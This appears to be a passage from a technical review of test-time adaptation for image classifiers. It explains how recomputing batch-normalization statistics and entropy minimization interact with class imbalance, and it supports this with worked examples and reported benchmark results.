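Recomputing the mean on a batch adds the same error to every image's activations, and this error does not depend on the corruption. The error is zero if the batch has the same class mix as the training set. If deer are more common in the batch than in training, the error points away from the deer mean, so deer images lose part of the evidence that they are deer. In a batch of only deer, subtracting the batch mean makes the average deer activation zero in every channel.

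The one-dimensional example makes the cost concrete. The two classes have means of +1 and −1 and unit variance, and a classifier trained on equal shares has its boundary at 0. Suppose that corruption lowers every measurement by 3. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| | Frozen, 50/50 | Frozen, 90/10 | Mean subtracted, 50/50 | Mean subtracted, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 61.8 |
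| Lowered by 3 | 51.1 | 12.0 | 84.1 | 61.8 |

Subtracting the mean repairs the corruption completely when the classes are balanced. When 90% of the batch is class +1, the clean measurements have a mean of 0.8, so subtracting the batch mean centres class +1 on 0.2 and class −1 on −1.8. Recall falls to 58% for the common class and rises to 96% for the rare one. On the corrupted measurements, subtracting the mean is still far better than doing nothing, but this depends on the direction of the corruption. If the corruption had raised every measurement by 3, the frozen classifier would have scored 90% by predicting class +1 almost every time.

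Subtracting 0.8 is equivalent to moving the boundary from 0 to 0.8. The best boundary for a 90/10 mix is −1.10, so adaptation moves the boundary in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the true class shares favours the common class in doubtful cases, but batch-norm adaptation biases predictions against the common class.

The layer also divides by the batch's standard deviation, which is smaller when one class dominates. It is 1.17 for the 90/10 batch and 1.41 for a balanced one, so activations come out about 21% too large. This scaling doesn't change predictions when the only decision boundary is at zero, but in a deep network it gives later layers inputs on the wrong scale.

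### A model with four classes

With only two classes there is only one wrong answer. Jang and Chung use four classes in two dimensions to work out which wrong class the classifier picks. Each class has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both directions, and the class means form a rectangle:

$$\mu_1=(d,\beta d),\quad \mu_2=(-d,\beta d),\quad \mu_3=(d,-\beta d),\quad \mu_4=(-d,-\beta d)$$

Since $\beta > 1$, class 1 is closest to class 2, then class 3, then class 4. The classes are equally common in training, so the best classifier uses only the signs of the two coordinates.

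At test time, corruption moves all four means by the same vector $\Delta$. The share of class 1 rises from 1/4 to $p$, that of class 4 falls to $1/2-p$, and classes 2 and 3 keep 1/4 each. Adaptation subtracts the overall mean, which is $\Delta + (2p-\tfrac12)(d,\beta d)$. This moves the centre of class 1 to

$$\mu_1' = \left(\tfrac32-2p\right)(d,\beta d)$$

At $p=0.25$ the class is back where it was in training. At $p=0.40$ it is only 0.7 times as far from both boundaries. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability that the classifier takes an image of class 1 for class 2 is

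$$P(1\to2)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\frac32-2p)d}{\sigma}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\frac32-2p)\beta d}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

For $d=2.5\sigma$ and $\beta=1.5$, the formula and its counterparts for the other classes give these rates, in per cent:

| Share of class 1 | 1 taken for 2 | 1 taken for 3 | 1 taken for 4 | 2 taken for 1 | Recall of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
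| 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 95.6 |
| 0.49 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 88.0 |

Jang and Chung draw three predictions from the model. The classifier mistakes the common class for a rarer one more often than the reverse (4.0% against 0.06% at a share of 0.40). The nearest wrong class receives the most errors. As the imbalance grows, confusion with class 2 increases faster than with the more distant class 3. Their proof of this last prediction requires the classes to be fairly well separated ($d > 2\sigma$).

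In the model, a class can also lose accuracy even if its share stays the same, when it shares a feature with a class that becomes more common. Class 3 keeps its share of 1/4, but at $p=0.40$ the classifier mislabels 4.0% of its examples as class 4. Class 3 has the same first coordinate as class 1, so subtracting the mean moves it just as close to the boundary.

### Long-tailed CIFAR-10-C

To test the predictions on images, Jang and Chung trained a ResNet-26 on balanced CIFAR-10 and ran it on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, in batches of 200. At $\rho=100$ such a batch contains about 81 airplanes and one truck. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes with no added corruption. Accuracies are in per cent:

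| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, frozen | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, batch-norm adaptation | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1, frozen | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10.1, batch-norm adaptation | 85.6 | 77.8 | 64.6 |

The frozen model's accuracy hardly changes as $\rho$ rises from 1 to 100, so the sets with fewer images of the tail classes are no harder in themselves. The adapted model loses 18.2 points on the corrupted images and 21.0 points on the uncorrupted ones over the same range. These similar losses fit the formula above, in which the error from the class mix does not depend on the corruption. The net effect of adaptation differs because it has almost nothing to correct in CIFAR-10.1.

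The confusion matrices agree with the model's main predictions. The head classes lose the most accuracy. When Jang and Chung reversed the order of class sizes, so that trucks became the most common class and airplanes the rarest, the largest losses moved to the newly common classes. This rules out the explanation that airplanes are just hard to recognise under batch-norm adaptation. Most of the errors occur between similar classes: airplane and ship, automobile and truck, cat and dog. The same pairs are confused on clean images and under all 15 corruptions, and the confusion becomes more prominent as $\rho$ rises from 1 to 10 to 100. Jang and Chung's correction module, DART, relies on this consistent pattern.

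Errors from a skewed training set also fall between similar classes, but in the opposite direction. A network trained on many automobiles and few trucks labels trucks as automobiles. Here the training set is balanced but the test set has many automobiles and few trucks, and the four-class model predicts that automobiles will be labeled as trucks. A confusion matrix in which a common class is often mistaken for a rare, similar one is therefore a sign that the batch statistics are causing the errors.

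Another of Jang and Chung's experiments suggests the same cause. MEMO is an adaptation method that makes a model's predictions more confident and more consistent across altered copies of an image. It scored 67.6% at $\rho=1$ and 71.4% at $\rho=100$ with the stored statistics, compared with 87.0% and 73.6% with batch statistics. The version with stored statistics also resets the model after each batch, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the statistics.

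Natural changes in class mix can be mild enough that adaptation still helps. The PACS dataset contains images of seven classes in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and the class shares differ between styles. Batch-norm adaptation raised average accuracy across styles from 60.7% to 72.5%. On OfficeHome, where the class shares differ much less, accuracy went from 60.8% to 60.4%. The outcome evidently depends on both the size of the label shift and how much of the change in appearance a new mean and variance can undo.

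### Streams with one dominant class

The long-tailed sets still mix several classes in every batch. Streams in which one class at a time dominates produce much larger losses. These are Jang and Chung's accuracies for batch-norm adaptation at severity 5, in per cent, with the dominant class's share in brackets:

| Benchmark | Frozen | Balanced | Mild | Strong | Nearly one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
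| CIFAR-10-C | 71.7 | 85.3 | 50.0 (69%) | 34.6 (85%) | 20.3 (99.8%) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.5 | 59.8 | 29.1 (67%) | 18.8 (83%) | 9.3 (99.8%) |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 31.5 | 19.8 (50%) | 8.4 (83%) | 3.4 (99.8%) |

Adaptation still does slightly better than the frozen model on ImageNet-C when one class has half the images, partly because the frozen model performs so poorly there. In every other imbalanced setting, adaptation does worse than the frozen model. The CIFAR-100-C figures may understate the problem for a camera that sees one class at a time. Each class dominates only 100 consecutive images in the CIFAR-100-C stream, so a batch of 200 should normally contain two dominant classes.

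Recomputing normalization statistics can create errors even when the overall class totals stay the same. In another test, Jang and Chung mixed all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and compared a shuffled stream with a Dirichlet-ordered one ($\delta=0.1$). Batch-norm adaptation scored 75.7% on the shuffled stream and 20.4% on the ordered one, while the frozen model scored 71.7% on both. An engineer who checked only the monthly class totals would see no label shift.

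Small batches create class imbalance by chance. On balanced CIFAR-10-C, adaptation scored 85.2% with batches of 200, 81.1% with batches of 16 and 71.5% with batches of four. The last score is no better than the frozen model's. A batch of four can contain at most four of the ten classes, although some of the drop must also come from estimating a mean and variance from so few images. The effect is small above about 100 images per batch. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 83.4% with batches of 128 and 83.6% with batches of 512, averaged over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5.

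### Why partial matching does less harm

Exact feature matching would do more damage than this, since it forces the training and test error rates to add up to at least the total variation distance between the two class mixes. A CIFAR-10 network normally makes few errors on its training images, so nearly all of that error would fall on the test set. For Jang and Chung's CIFAR-10-C experiments, the distances and the measured test errors are, in per cent:

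| Class mix | Distance from equal shares | Test error with batch-norm adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 14.8 |
| Long-tailed, ρ = 10 | 29 | 21.0 |
| Long-tailed, ρ = 100 | 49 | 33.0 |
| One class with 69% | 59 | 50.0 |
| One class with 85% | 75 | 65.4 |
| One class with 99.8% | 90 | 79.7 |

At $\rho=100$, exact matching would force an error of 49%. The measured error is 16 points lower, even though it includes errors unrelated to the class mix. The approximate version of the bound therefore implies that the final features for training and test images still differ by at least 0.16 minus the training error.

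Batch normalization leaves this difference because it matches only each channel's mean and variance, and distributions with the same mean and variance can still have different shapes. In the four-class model at $p=0.40$, the test data have exactly the same mean as the training data after centring, but 40% of the points still lie in a cluster at the upper right. The classifier predicts class 1 for 38% of the images, close to the true share, and its overall error is 2.9%. If adaptation had matched the entire distribution, the classifier would have had to predict each class 25% of the time, and the two error rates would have added up to at least 15%.

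Jang and Chung also found, on images, that the adapted network's average predictions were somewhat closer to an even split across classes than the true class mix was, but still reflected which classes were common.

### Severity and the number of classes present

Whether adaptation pays depends on both shifts at once. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 500 images from one, three, five or all ten classes. They also used a ResNet-26 trained on balanced data. The table gives the change in accuracy from batch-norm adaptation, in percentage points relative to the frozen model:

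| Classes in the batch | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −75.1 | −70.2 | −65.5 | −60.5 | −53.7 | −42.2 |
| 3 | −32.4 | −28.1 | −24.2 | −19.4 | −13.4 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −15.2 | −13.0 | −9.6 | −4.9 | +0.1 | +9.0 |
| 10 | −1.6 | +2.2 | +6.3 | +10.8 | +16.4 | +25.2 |

On average, adaptation breaks even at severity 4 with five classes and never breaks even with three or fewer. Results vary widely across corruptions and batches, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points around the gain of 9.0 points.

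In the one-class row, the accuracy loss from adaptation shrinks as corruption worsens only because the frozen model gets worse. The frozen model's accuracy falls from 95.0% on clean images to 59.2% at severity 5. Adding the row's changes to these figures shows that the adapted model is about equally bad throughout, with 19.9% accuracy on clean images and 17.0% at severity 5.

Vianna and colleagues also tested a network that detects fatty liver disease in ultrasound images. Its training data were themselves imbalanced, with 84% of images from patients with the disease. The test images in this experiment came from the same hospital, so there was no change in equipment or patient population:

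| Share of images with the disease | Frozen accuracy (%) | Change with batch-norm adaptation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.6 | −29.7 |
| 50% | 71.9 | −4.7 |
| 84% (as in training) | 82.3 | +0.8 |
| 100% | 92.2 | −7.8 |

Adaptation did not lower accuracy on the batch with the same imbalanced class mix as the training data, but it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on the balanced batch. The formula for the shifted mean implies this, since the error depends on the difference between the batch mix and the training mix. Rebalancing the batches would therefore be the wrong fix for a network trained on imbalanced data.

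### Why later layers are more sensitive

Early layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and textures that most classes share, so the class means are close together and a batch of only deer images has nearly the same statistics as a mixed batch. In later layers, each class forms a tight, separate cluster. Recomputing the mean from a single-class batch in these layers shifts the data by the full distance between that class's cluster and the overall mean.

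Vianna and colleagues add that in the last layers of a well-trained network, the cluster centres are roughly at right angles to each other. Suppose that deer, foxes and badgers have the average features (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), and that the classifier picks the largest coordinate. A balanced batch has a mean of about (1.7, 1.7, 1.7). After this mean is subtracted, the average deer's first coordinate is still 5 higher than the other two. A batch of only deer has a mean of (5, 0, 0). Subtracting it turns the average deer into (0, 0, 0), so the label depends on random variation. Subtracting the same mean from the average fox gives (−5, 5, 0), which is still clearly classified as a fox.

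This explains an odd result in their CIFAR-10 tests. After they recomputed the statistics from images of a single class, accuracy on that class collapsed, while accuracy on the absent classes fell little or even rose slightly. In the four-class model, by contrast, class 3 loses accuracy along with class 1. The results differ because two classes share each coordinate value in the four-class model, whereas clusters at right angles share nothing.

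Two experiments by Vianna and colleagues support the idea that the harm from recomputing statistics depends on layer depth. In the first, they recomputed statistics only up to a chosen layer and kept the stored ones after it. On uncorrupted images from a few classes, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as they included later layers. On corrupted images, stopping somewhere between layers 8 and 15 kept much of the benefit and did much less damage under label shift. The second experiment identified the channels whose statistics changed most. A one-class batch and a balanced batch shared more of these channels in early layers than in late ones. The channels also differed between batches of airplanes and batches of cats, so a fixed list of channels to protect would not suit every stream of images.

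### Adapting only some channels

Their repair follows from these findings. Before deployment, they pass training images of each class through the network and score how far the class moves every channel from its stored mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$:

$$W^2 = (\mu_s-\mu_c)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_c)^2$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's statistics for class $c$ alone. A weighted sum over classes gives the channel's sensitivity to the class mix. At test time, the most sensitive channels in each layer keep their stored statistics and the others take those of the batch. The protected fraction rises in equal steps from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last. The method makes one pass with equal class weights, uses the resulting predictions to estimate the class mix, and makes a second pass with the new weights.

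On one-class batches, this reduces the loss on clean images from 75.1 points to 8.0, and at severity 5 it turns a loss of 42.2 points into a gain of 3.8. With three classes at severity 5, the gain is 16.9 points. On balanced batches at severity 5, it reduces the gain slightly, from 25.2 points to 23.1.

Most of the benefit comes from setting how much of each layer to protect according to its depth. When Vianna and colleagues kept those fractions but picked the channels at random, the loss on clean one-class batches fell to 21.9 points. Choosing channels by their scores with equal class weights reduced it to 14.1, and re-estimating the weights reduced it to 8.0. Using the true class mix instead of an estimate gained another 0.2 points on clean images and 4.3 points at severity 5, where the predictions used for the estimate are less reliable. The method needs labelled training data before deployment,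 and on one-class batches it still does worse than the frozen model at every severity below 5.

### Statistics from single images or from balanced classes

Another approach is to stop using the batch as the unit. NOTE, a method from 2022, replaces batch normalization with instance-aware normalization, which compares each image's own channel statistics with the stored ones. A small difference could be due to the content of the image, so the layer keeps the stored value. A large difference probably reflects corruption, so the layer moves the stored value toward the image's. For the mean, with a threshold $\lambda$,

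$$\mu = \mu_s + \operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_s)\,\max\big(|\mu_i-\mu_s|-\lambda,\ 0\big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of the channel over the single image. The threshold is $k\sigma_s/\sqrt{L}$ for a feature map with $L$ positions, and the variance has a similar rule. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and 64 positions. With $k=4$, the threshold is 1. An image with a mean of 3.5 keeps the stored 4, while a blurred image with a mean of 2 gets 3. The correction is only partial, but the other images in the batch have no influence on it. A channel that responds strongly to a large pair of antlers can still exceed the threshold, so the method does not remove all dependence on class.

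NOTE also keeps a small memory with about the same number of images from each predicted class and updates the model's parameters on those images. In Jang and Chung's tests, the complete method scored 81.8%, 81.1% and 79.8% on CIFAR-10-C at $\rho=1$, 10 and 100. The imbalance lowered its score by 2.0 points, compared with 18.2 for plain batch-norm adaptation, but NOTE scored 3.4 points lower than plain adaptation on the balanced set. These scores do not separate the effect of the new layers from that of the memory. Installing the layers required 30 further rounds of training on labelled data. On OfficeHome, NOTE scored 53.7%, below the frozen model's 60.8%.

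Averaging statistics over many batches helps only if the imbalance is temporary. DELTA, another adaptation method, normalizes with a running average of past batches. DELTA combined with TENT scored 70.4% at $\rho=100$, the same as TENT alone, because every batch in a long-tailed set has the same skew, so the running average has it too. On a stream where deer dominate one hour and foxes the next, a long enough average would better reflect the overall mix of animals.

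Class-balanced normalization, the approach in TRIBE, deals with persistent skew more directly. The layer keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ for each class, sorts incoming images by pseudo-label, and combines the classes with equal weight:

$$\mu = \frac1K\sum_k \mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1K\sum_k\left[\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2\right]$$

If the labels are correct, subtracting the unweighted average of the two class means solves the one-dimensional example. Corruption lowers the class means from +1 and −1 to −2 and −4. Their average is −3 regardless of how common each class is, so subtracting it removes only the corruption, and accuracy returns to 84.1%.

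Pseudo-labels are a weak substitute for true labels when the adaptation error is already present. If the layer labels a single 90/10 batch with the predictions of the batch-norm-adapted classifier, the "−1" group consists mostly of misclassified members of class +1. Averaging the two group means then removes hardly any of the error, and accuracy rises only from 61.8% to about 63%. Running averages provide better starting values than a single batch, but they also include any mistake that the pseudo-labels repeat. Weighting the group means equally suits only a network trained on balanced classes. The ultrasound network would need weights of 16% and 84%.

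### Layers that do not use the batch

A network can also do without batch statistics. Group normalization computes a mean and variance over a group of channels within one image, and layer normalization uses all the channels. Other images then cannot affect a prediction through the normalization. The 2023 paper introducing SAR, a method for streams with small batches and uneven classes, recommends networks with these layers. To make entropy minimization more stable, SAR also skips images with very uncertain predictions and looks for parameter values at which small changes do not raise the loss much.

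Those safeguards don't repair batch statistics. When Jang and Chung ran SAR on networks with batch normalization, it scored 86.8% on balanced CIFAR-10-C but 68.2% at $\rho=100$, barely above plain batch-norm adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, its accuracy fell from 61.0% to 7.8% when nearly all images in each stretch came from one class. These results don't count against SAR on the architectures recommended for it, but on an ordinary ResNet it gives little of the intended protection.

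Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization also has drawbacks. Layer normalization can cancel a change that scales all channels equally, such as a general loss of contrast in the features. But if blur weakens the channels for fine texture and not those for broad shapes, the imbalance remains, whereas batch-norm adaptation would correct each channel separately. An existing network also needs retraining after the switch, so layer normalization is mainly an option for new models.

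### Vision transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalization, so an imbalanced batch cannot cause errors in the way described above. The label-shift tests on clean images in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, from October 2026, are consistent with this. Six methods besides the paper's own, including SAR, each changed the transformer's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But the imbalance in these tests was mild, and a ResNet's accuracy might well have changed just as little.

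An adaptation method can also reintroduce the problem without changing the transformer's layers. The paper's own method, TALOR, computes a running mean of the features just before the final classifier, in the directions that affect the scores most, and subtracts it. On ImageNet-C streams that also contained images of unknown classes, this subtraction alone raised accuracy on the known classes from 49.8% to 54.8%. The paper acknowledges that part of the mean comes from the class mix, and the method removes that part along with the corruption.

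The TALOR paper argues that this step is safe partly because images that receive the same correction keep their distances from one another. This offers little protection because the final classifier stays fixed. In the one-dimensional example, subtracting 0.8 preserves every distance between measurements, but recall of the common class still falls from 84% to 58%. The empirical evidence is reassuring only for mild imbalance, because TALOR's loss on clean images grew from 0.06 points at an imbalance ratio of 1 to 0.46 at a ratio of 100. TALOR's running mean gives each new batch of 64 images a weight of 10%, so after 22 batches containing only deer, or about 1,400 images, deer would account for 90% of the mean. The paper doesn't test a stream like that.

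## How learning from the model's own predictions amplifies class bias

Vision transformers avoid the error from batch statistics, but they can still become biased towards some classes if they learn from their own predictions. Each parameter update affects the model's predictions on all later images, and the model then learns from those predictions.

### One update, step by step

Entropy minimization lowers $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ for each image. If a gradient step of size $\eta$ could act on the logits directly, it would change them by

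$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(z_i - \bar z), \qquad \bar z = \sum_j p_j z_j$$

The step raises every logit that is above the weighted average $\bar z$ and lowers every logit that is below it. The true label does not appear in the formula. *ZeroSiam* (2025) also notes that minimizing entropy raises the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the right class.

For the picture with logits of 2.0 for deer, 1.0 for fox and 0.1 for badger, $\bar z$ is 1.57, and a step of size 1 changes the logits to 2.28, 0.86 and −0.04. The probability of deer rises from 0.66 to 0.75. If the picture shows a blurred fox, the step has made the model more confident in a wrong prediction.

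TENT changes the scale and shift parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which act on every picture, so it can't adjust the logits of a single picture alone. Suppose for simplicity that the update changes all pictures' logits by the same amounts. The next picture shows a fox, and its logits before the update are 1.0 for deer and 1.2 for fox. The update changes them to 1.28 and 1.06, so the model now predicts deer, and learning from this picture raises the deer logit again.

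### Overlapping classes and collapse

Clear pictures of foxes counteract this bias, and enough of them keep it small. Whether there are enough depends on how well the classes are separated. Suppose the two classes in the one-dimensional example are equally common, with centres at +1 and −1, and updates can only move the boundary. Average entropy is high when many measurements lie near the boundary. With centres this close, the measurements are densest around 0, so the correct boundary, at 0, has the highest average entropy. A boundary that starts at 0.1 keeps moving right until the classifier assigns nearly everything to class −1, and accuracy falls from 84% to 50%. With centres at +2 and −2, few measurements lie around 0, and a boundary that starts at 0.1 moves back towards 0.

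*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in image networks. Corruption or a change of equipment makes the features of different classes overlap, and some classes gain predictions at the expense of others. Entropy minimization then pulls the overlapping features closer together. The networks use group normalization, so batch statistics are not involved. The table tracks the class predicted most often after adaptation. The tissue classifier was trained at one hospital and tested at two others, and all figures are percentages of the images.

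| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |
| Breast tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Breast tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |

At hospital 4, entropy minimization moved the predictions closer to the true shares. At hospital 5, where the initial bias was larger, it eliminated tumour predictions altogether. Four cases are too few to establish a threshold between these outcomes. The fog result shows that predictions can collapse without label shift, and onto a class that is uncommon in both the training and test data. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes images look like geysers.

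Low entropy is also a poor sign that adaptation has worked. DeYO is a method that minimizes entropy on selected images. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it to adapt a model to zoom-blurred images five times, changing only the random seed. The final entropies all lay between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

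On ImageNet-C streams with shifting class frequencies, Shamsi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 21.2% for TENT and 30.6% for the frozen model, both with group normalization. TENT raised accuracy on pixelated images from 28.4% to 54.9% but lowered it on foggy ones from 33.6% to 1.0%. Nielen and colleagues found a much smaller loss on streams where the classes arrive one at a time, with 30.3% for TENT and 31.4% for the frozen model. TENT scored 32.2% on the same images in random order, so the class order lowered its accuracy by only about two points. Every class appears in turn in such a stream, which may keep the updates from building up in favour of one class.

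### Starting from a long-tailed training set

A model can also learn a class bias during training. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, using balanced softmax to remove the class prior from its scores. They then tested it on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 in batches of 64. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the imbalance ratio of each test set.

| | Forward 50 | Forward 10 | Uniform | Reversed 10 | Reversed 50 |
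|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 56.8 | 52.8 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 78.6 | 71.8 | 53.2 | 35.0 | 25.2 |
| TENT | 80.4 | 71.3 | 43.7 | 28.6 | 20.3 |

The frozen model's drop of 22.9 points comes only from counting the classes differently. Even with balanced softmax, the model recognises classes with many training images much better than the others.

Batch-norm adaptation gains 21.8 points on the most strongly forward set and loses 8.7 on the most strongly reversed one. Both sets have the same corruptions, so the difference must come from the class mix. Reversed batches consist mostly of classes that were rare in training, and subtracting the batch mean removes part of the evidence for those classes.

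The difference in accuracy between TENT and batch-norm adaptation shows the effect of TENT's parameter updates. The updates add 1.8 points on the forward-50 set, where the classes the model already favours are also the common ones, and remove another 4.9 points on the reversed-50 set. Surprisingly, the largest loss, 9.5 points, is on the uniform set, probably because that set is larger. It contains 10,000 images, or about 156 batches, while a set with a ratio of 50 made in the usual way has about 2,800 images, or 44 batches. The model is therefore updated more than three times as often on the uniform set, and each update can reinforce its bias.

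The ImageNet-C results fit this explanation. At severity 3, TENT and batch-norm adaptation score nearly the same on the reversed-50 set (27.3% and 27.2%), but TENT is 4.6 points worse on the much larger uniform set. On CIFAR-100-C, both methods still beat the frozen model's 11.1% on the reversed-50 set, though TENT by only 0.1 points. So how far adaptation falls below the frozen model varies a lot between benchmarks.

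Park and colleagues also trained a model on rendered 3D objects and tested it on real photographs with the class frequencies reversed. The frozen model scored 51.5%, batch-norm adaptation 49.3% and TENT 48.7%, so the problem also occurs without artificial corruption.

### Drift of the normalization shift

Balanced training doesn't prevent the feedback if the stream itself is lopsided. Weerasinghe and colleagues trace it to the shift parameter $\beta$ of a normalization layer. Let $\omega_i$ be the final classifier's weights for class $i$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of how much the final features change when the layer's output changes slightly. The direction in which $\beta$ raises the logit of class $i$ fastest is then $a_i = J^\top \omega_i$, and the update from one image is

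$$\Delta\beta = \eta \sum_i p_i\,(z_i-\bar z)\,a_i$$

On a stream of deer, the deer term is positive on picture after picture, so $\beta$ moves repeatedly along $a_{\text{deer}}$. If it moves a total distance $s$ in that direction and $a_{\text{deer}}$ has length 1, the logit of each class $k$ changes by

$$\Delta z_k = s\;a_k\cdot a_{\text{deer}}$$

Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for deer, (0.6, 0.8) for fox and (0, 1) for badger. When $s$ reaches 2, the deer logit has risen by 2.0, the fox logit by 1.2 and the badger logit not at all. On every later picture of a badger, the badger logit is at a disadvantage of 2.0 against the deer logit.

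The proof that $\beta$ ends up pointing along $a_{\text{deer}}$ assumes that the Jacobian $J$ stays the same while the layer changes. Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that $J$ changes too, and expect $\beta$ to follow the changing direction approximately. The proof also assumes that each update has the same strength, but updates get weaker as predictions become confident. With two classes, the push on the difference between their logits is $p(1-p)$ times that difference, which is 0.21 for a difference of 2 but 0.03 for a difference of 5.

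Two further steps in the derivation are not rigorous. First, it drops the terms for the other classes. The coefficients $p_i(z_i-\bar z)$ add up to zero, so those of the other classes together are as large as the deer coefficient, though the terms may partly cancel when they are spread over hundreds of classes. Second, the deer logit is certain to rise most only if no other class has a longer vector $a_k$ pointing in a similar direction. The derivation is therefore best read as an explanation of why the drift tends to favour the dominant class.

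Experiments provide evidence of that tendency. Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and added heavy noise to the test images. They then adapted one copy of the network to noisy images of all ten digits and another to noisy images of 5s only. The copy adapted to all ten digits stayed accurate, while the copy adapted only to 5s improved at first and then declined over several thousand steps as its features for other digits moved towards those for 5.

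They also adapted a ResNet-50 to 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet-C classes, using 150,000 images per corruption, many of them repeats. Throughout, they measured accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes, so a model that forgot the 900 absent classes would score badly. EATA, one of the methods in the table, updates the model only on images it classifies confidently and that add something new. The last two columns show how far peak accuracy exceeds average accuracy over the stream, as a percentage of the average. A large value means that the model got worse after its peak.

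| Method | Accuracy (%) | With log prior in the loss | Peak above average (%) | With log prior in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | – | – | – |
| TENT | 23.7 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 4.7 |
| EATA | 25.9 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 |
| SAR | 32.6 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 5.4 |

The paper labels these results severity 5 in one table and severity 3 in another, though the frozen model's 18.0% accuracy matches other measurements at severity 5. TENT still beats the frozen model on average, but on low-contrast images its accuracy peaked at about 19% and averaged only 4.9%, below the frozen model's 5.4%. TENT was also unstable on a vision transformer, where its peak accuracy was 95.2% above its average, so drift doesn't require batch normalization.

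### Why the log prior weakens the drift

The remedy in the table is to minimize the entropy of adjusted logits $z_i' = z_i + \tau\log\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is a running estimate of the share of class $i$ in the stream. The adjustment raises the logit of the class that is already too strong, but only inside the loss. The adjusted prediction for a typical deer picture is already confident, so there is little entropy to remove and $\beta$ barely moves.

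Suppose a two-class stream contains 90% deer and 10% foxes, and the correct class leads by 2 logits on every picture. Entropy minimization pushes the model towards deer with a strength of 0.21 on each deer picture and towards fox with the same strength on each fox picture, so the average push is 0.17 towards deer. Adding the log prior to the logits shifts the difference between them by 2.2 in favor of deer. The push on deer pictures and the average push both fall to 0.06. The drift towards deer is then about a third as strong, though fox pictures now also push the model slightly towards deer.

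Weerasinghe and colleagues give a second reason, that the log prior adds a term opposing the drift. In their formula, however, this term has the same sign as the drift for a dominant class, so the fading gradient is the better explanation. The fading gradient also explains why the method depends on a good start. On vision transformers, they wait 100 steps before using the estimated prior because early errors in it can cause a collapse.

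### Opposite effects on the dominant class

Recomputing batch statistics pushes deer pictures towards other species, while repeated updates pull other species towards deer. These effects coexist because they work at different speeds. The one-dimensional example with a 90/10 mix shows how they combine. Subtracting the batch mean at once moves the boundary from 0 to 0.8. Average entropy is highest with the boundary near 0.9, so entropy updates move it left from 0.8, through the positions in this table:

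| Boundary | Recall of common class (%) | Recall of rare class (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57.9 | 96.4 | 61.8 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| −1.10 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 93.0 |
| −3 | about 100 | 2.3 | 90.2 |

The updates first undo the error from the batch mean, then reach the best boundary for this mix, at −1.10. They continue past it because entropy keeps falling. Accuracy on the stream is still above 90% when the classifier misses nearly every member of the rare class, so it hardly reveals the problem.

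The damage becomes obvious when the class mix changes. Suppose the updates have brought the boundary to −1.10, the sum of 0.8 from the batch mean and a learned shift of −1.9. If the next batch is balanced, its mean is 0, so only the learned shift remains and the boundary is at −1.9. Recall of class −1 is then 18%, and accuracy is 59%. This would happen with a camera trap when its run of deer ended.

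When a model is trained on long-tailed data and tested on a reversed stream, as in Park and colleagues' reversed sets, both effects harm the classes that were rare in training. Batch statistics remove evidence for these classes because they are common in the test batches, and the updates bias the model toward the classes that were common in training.

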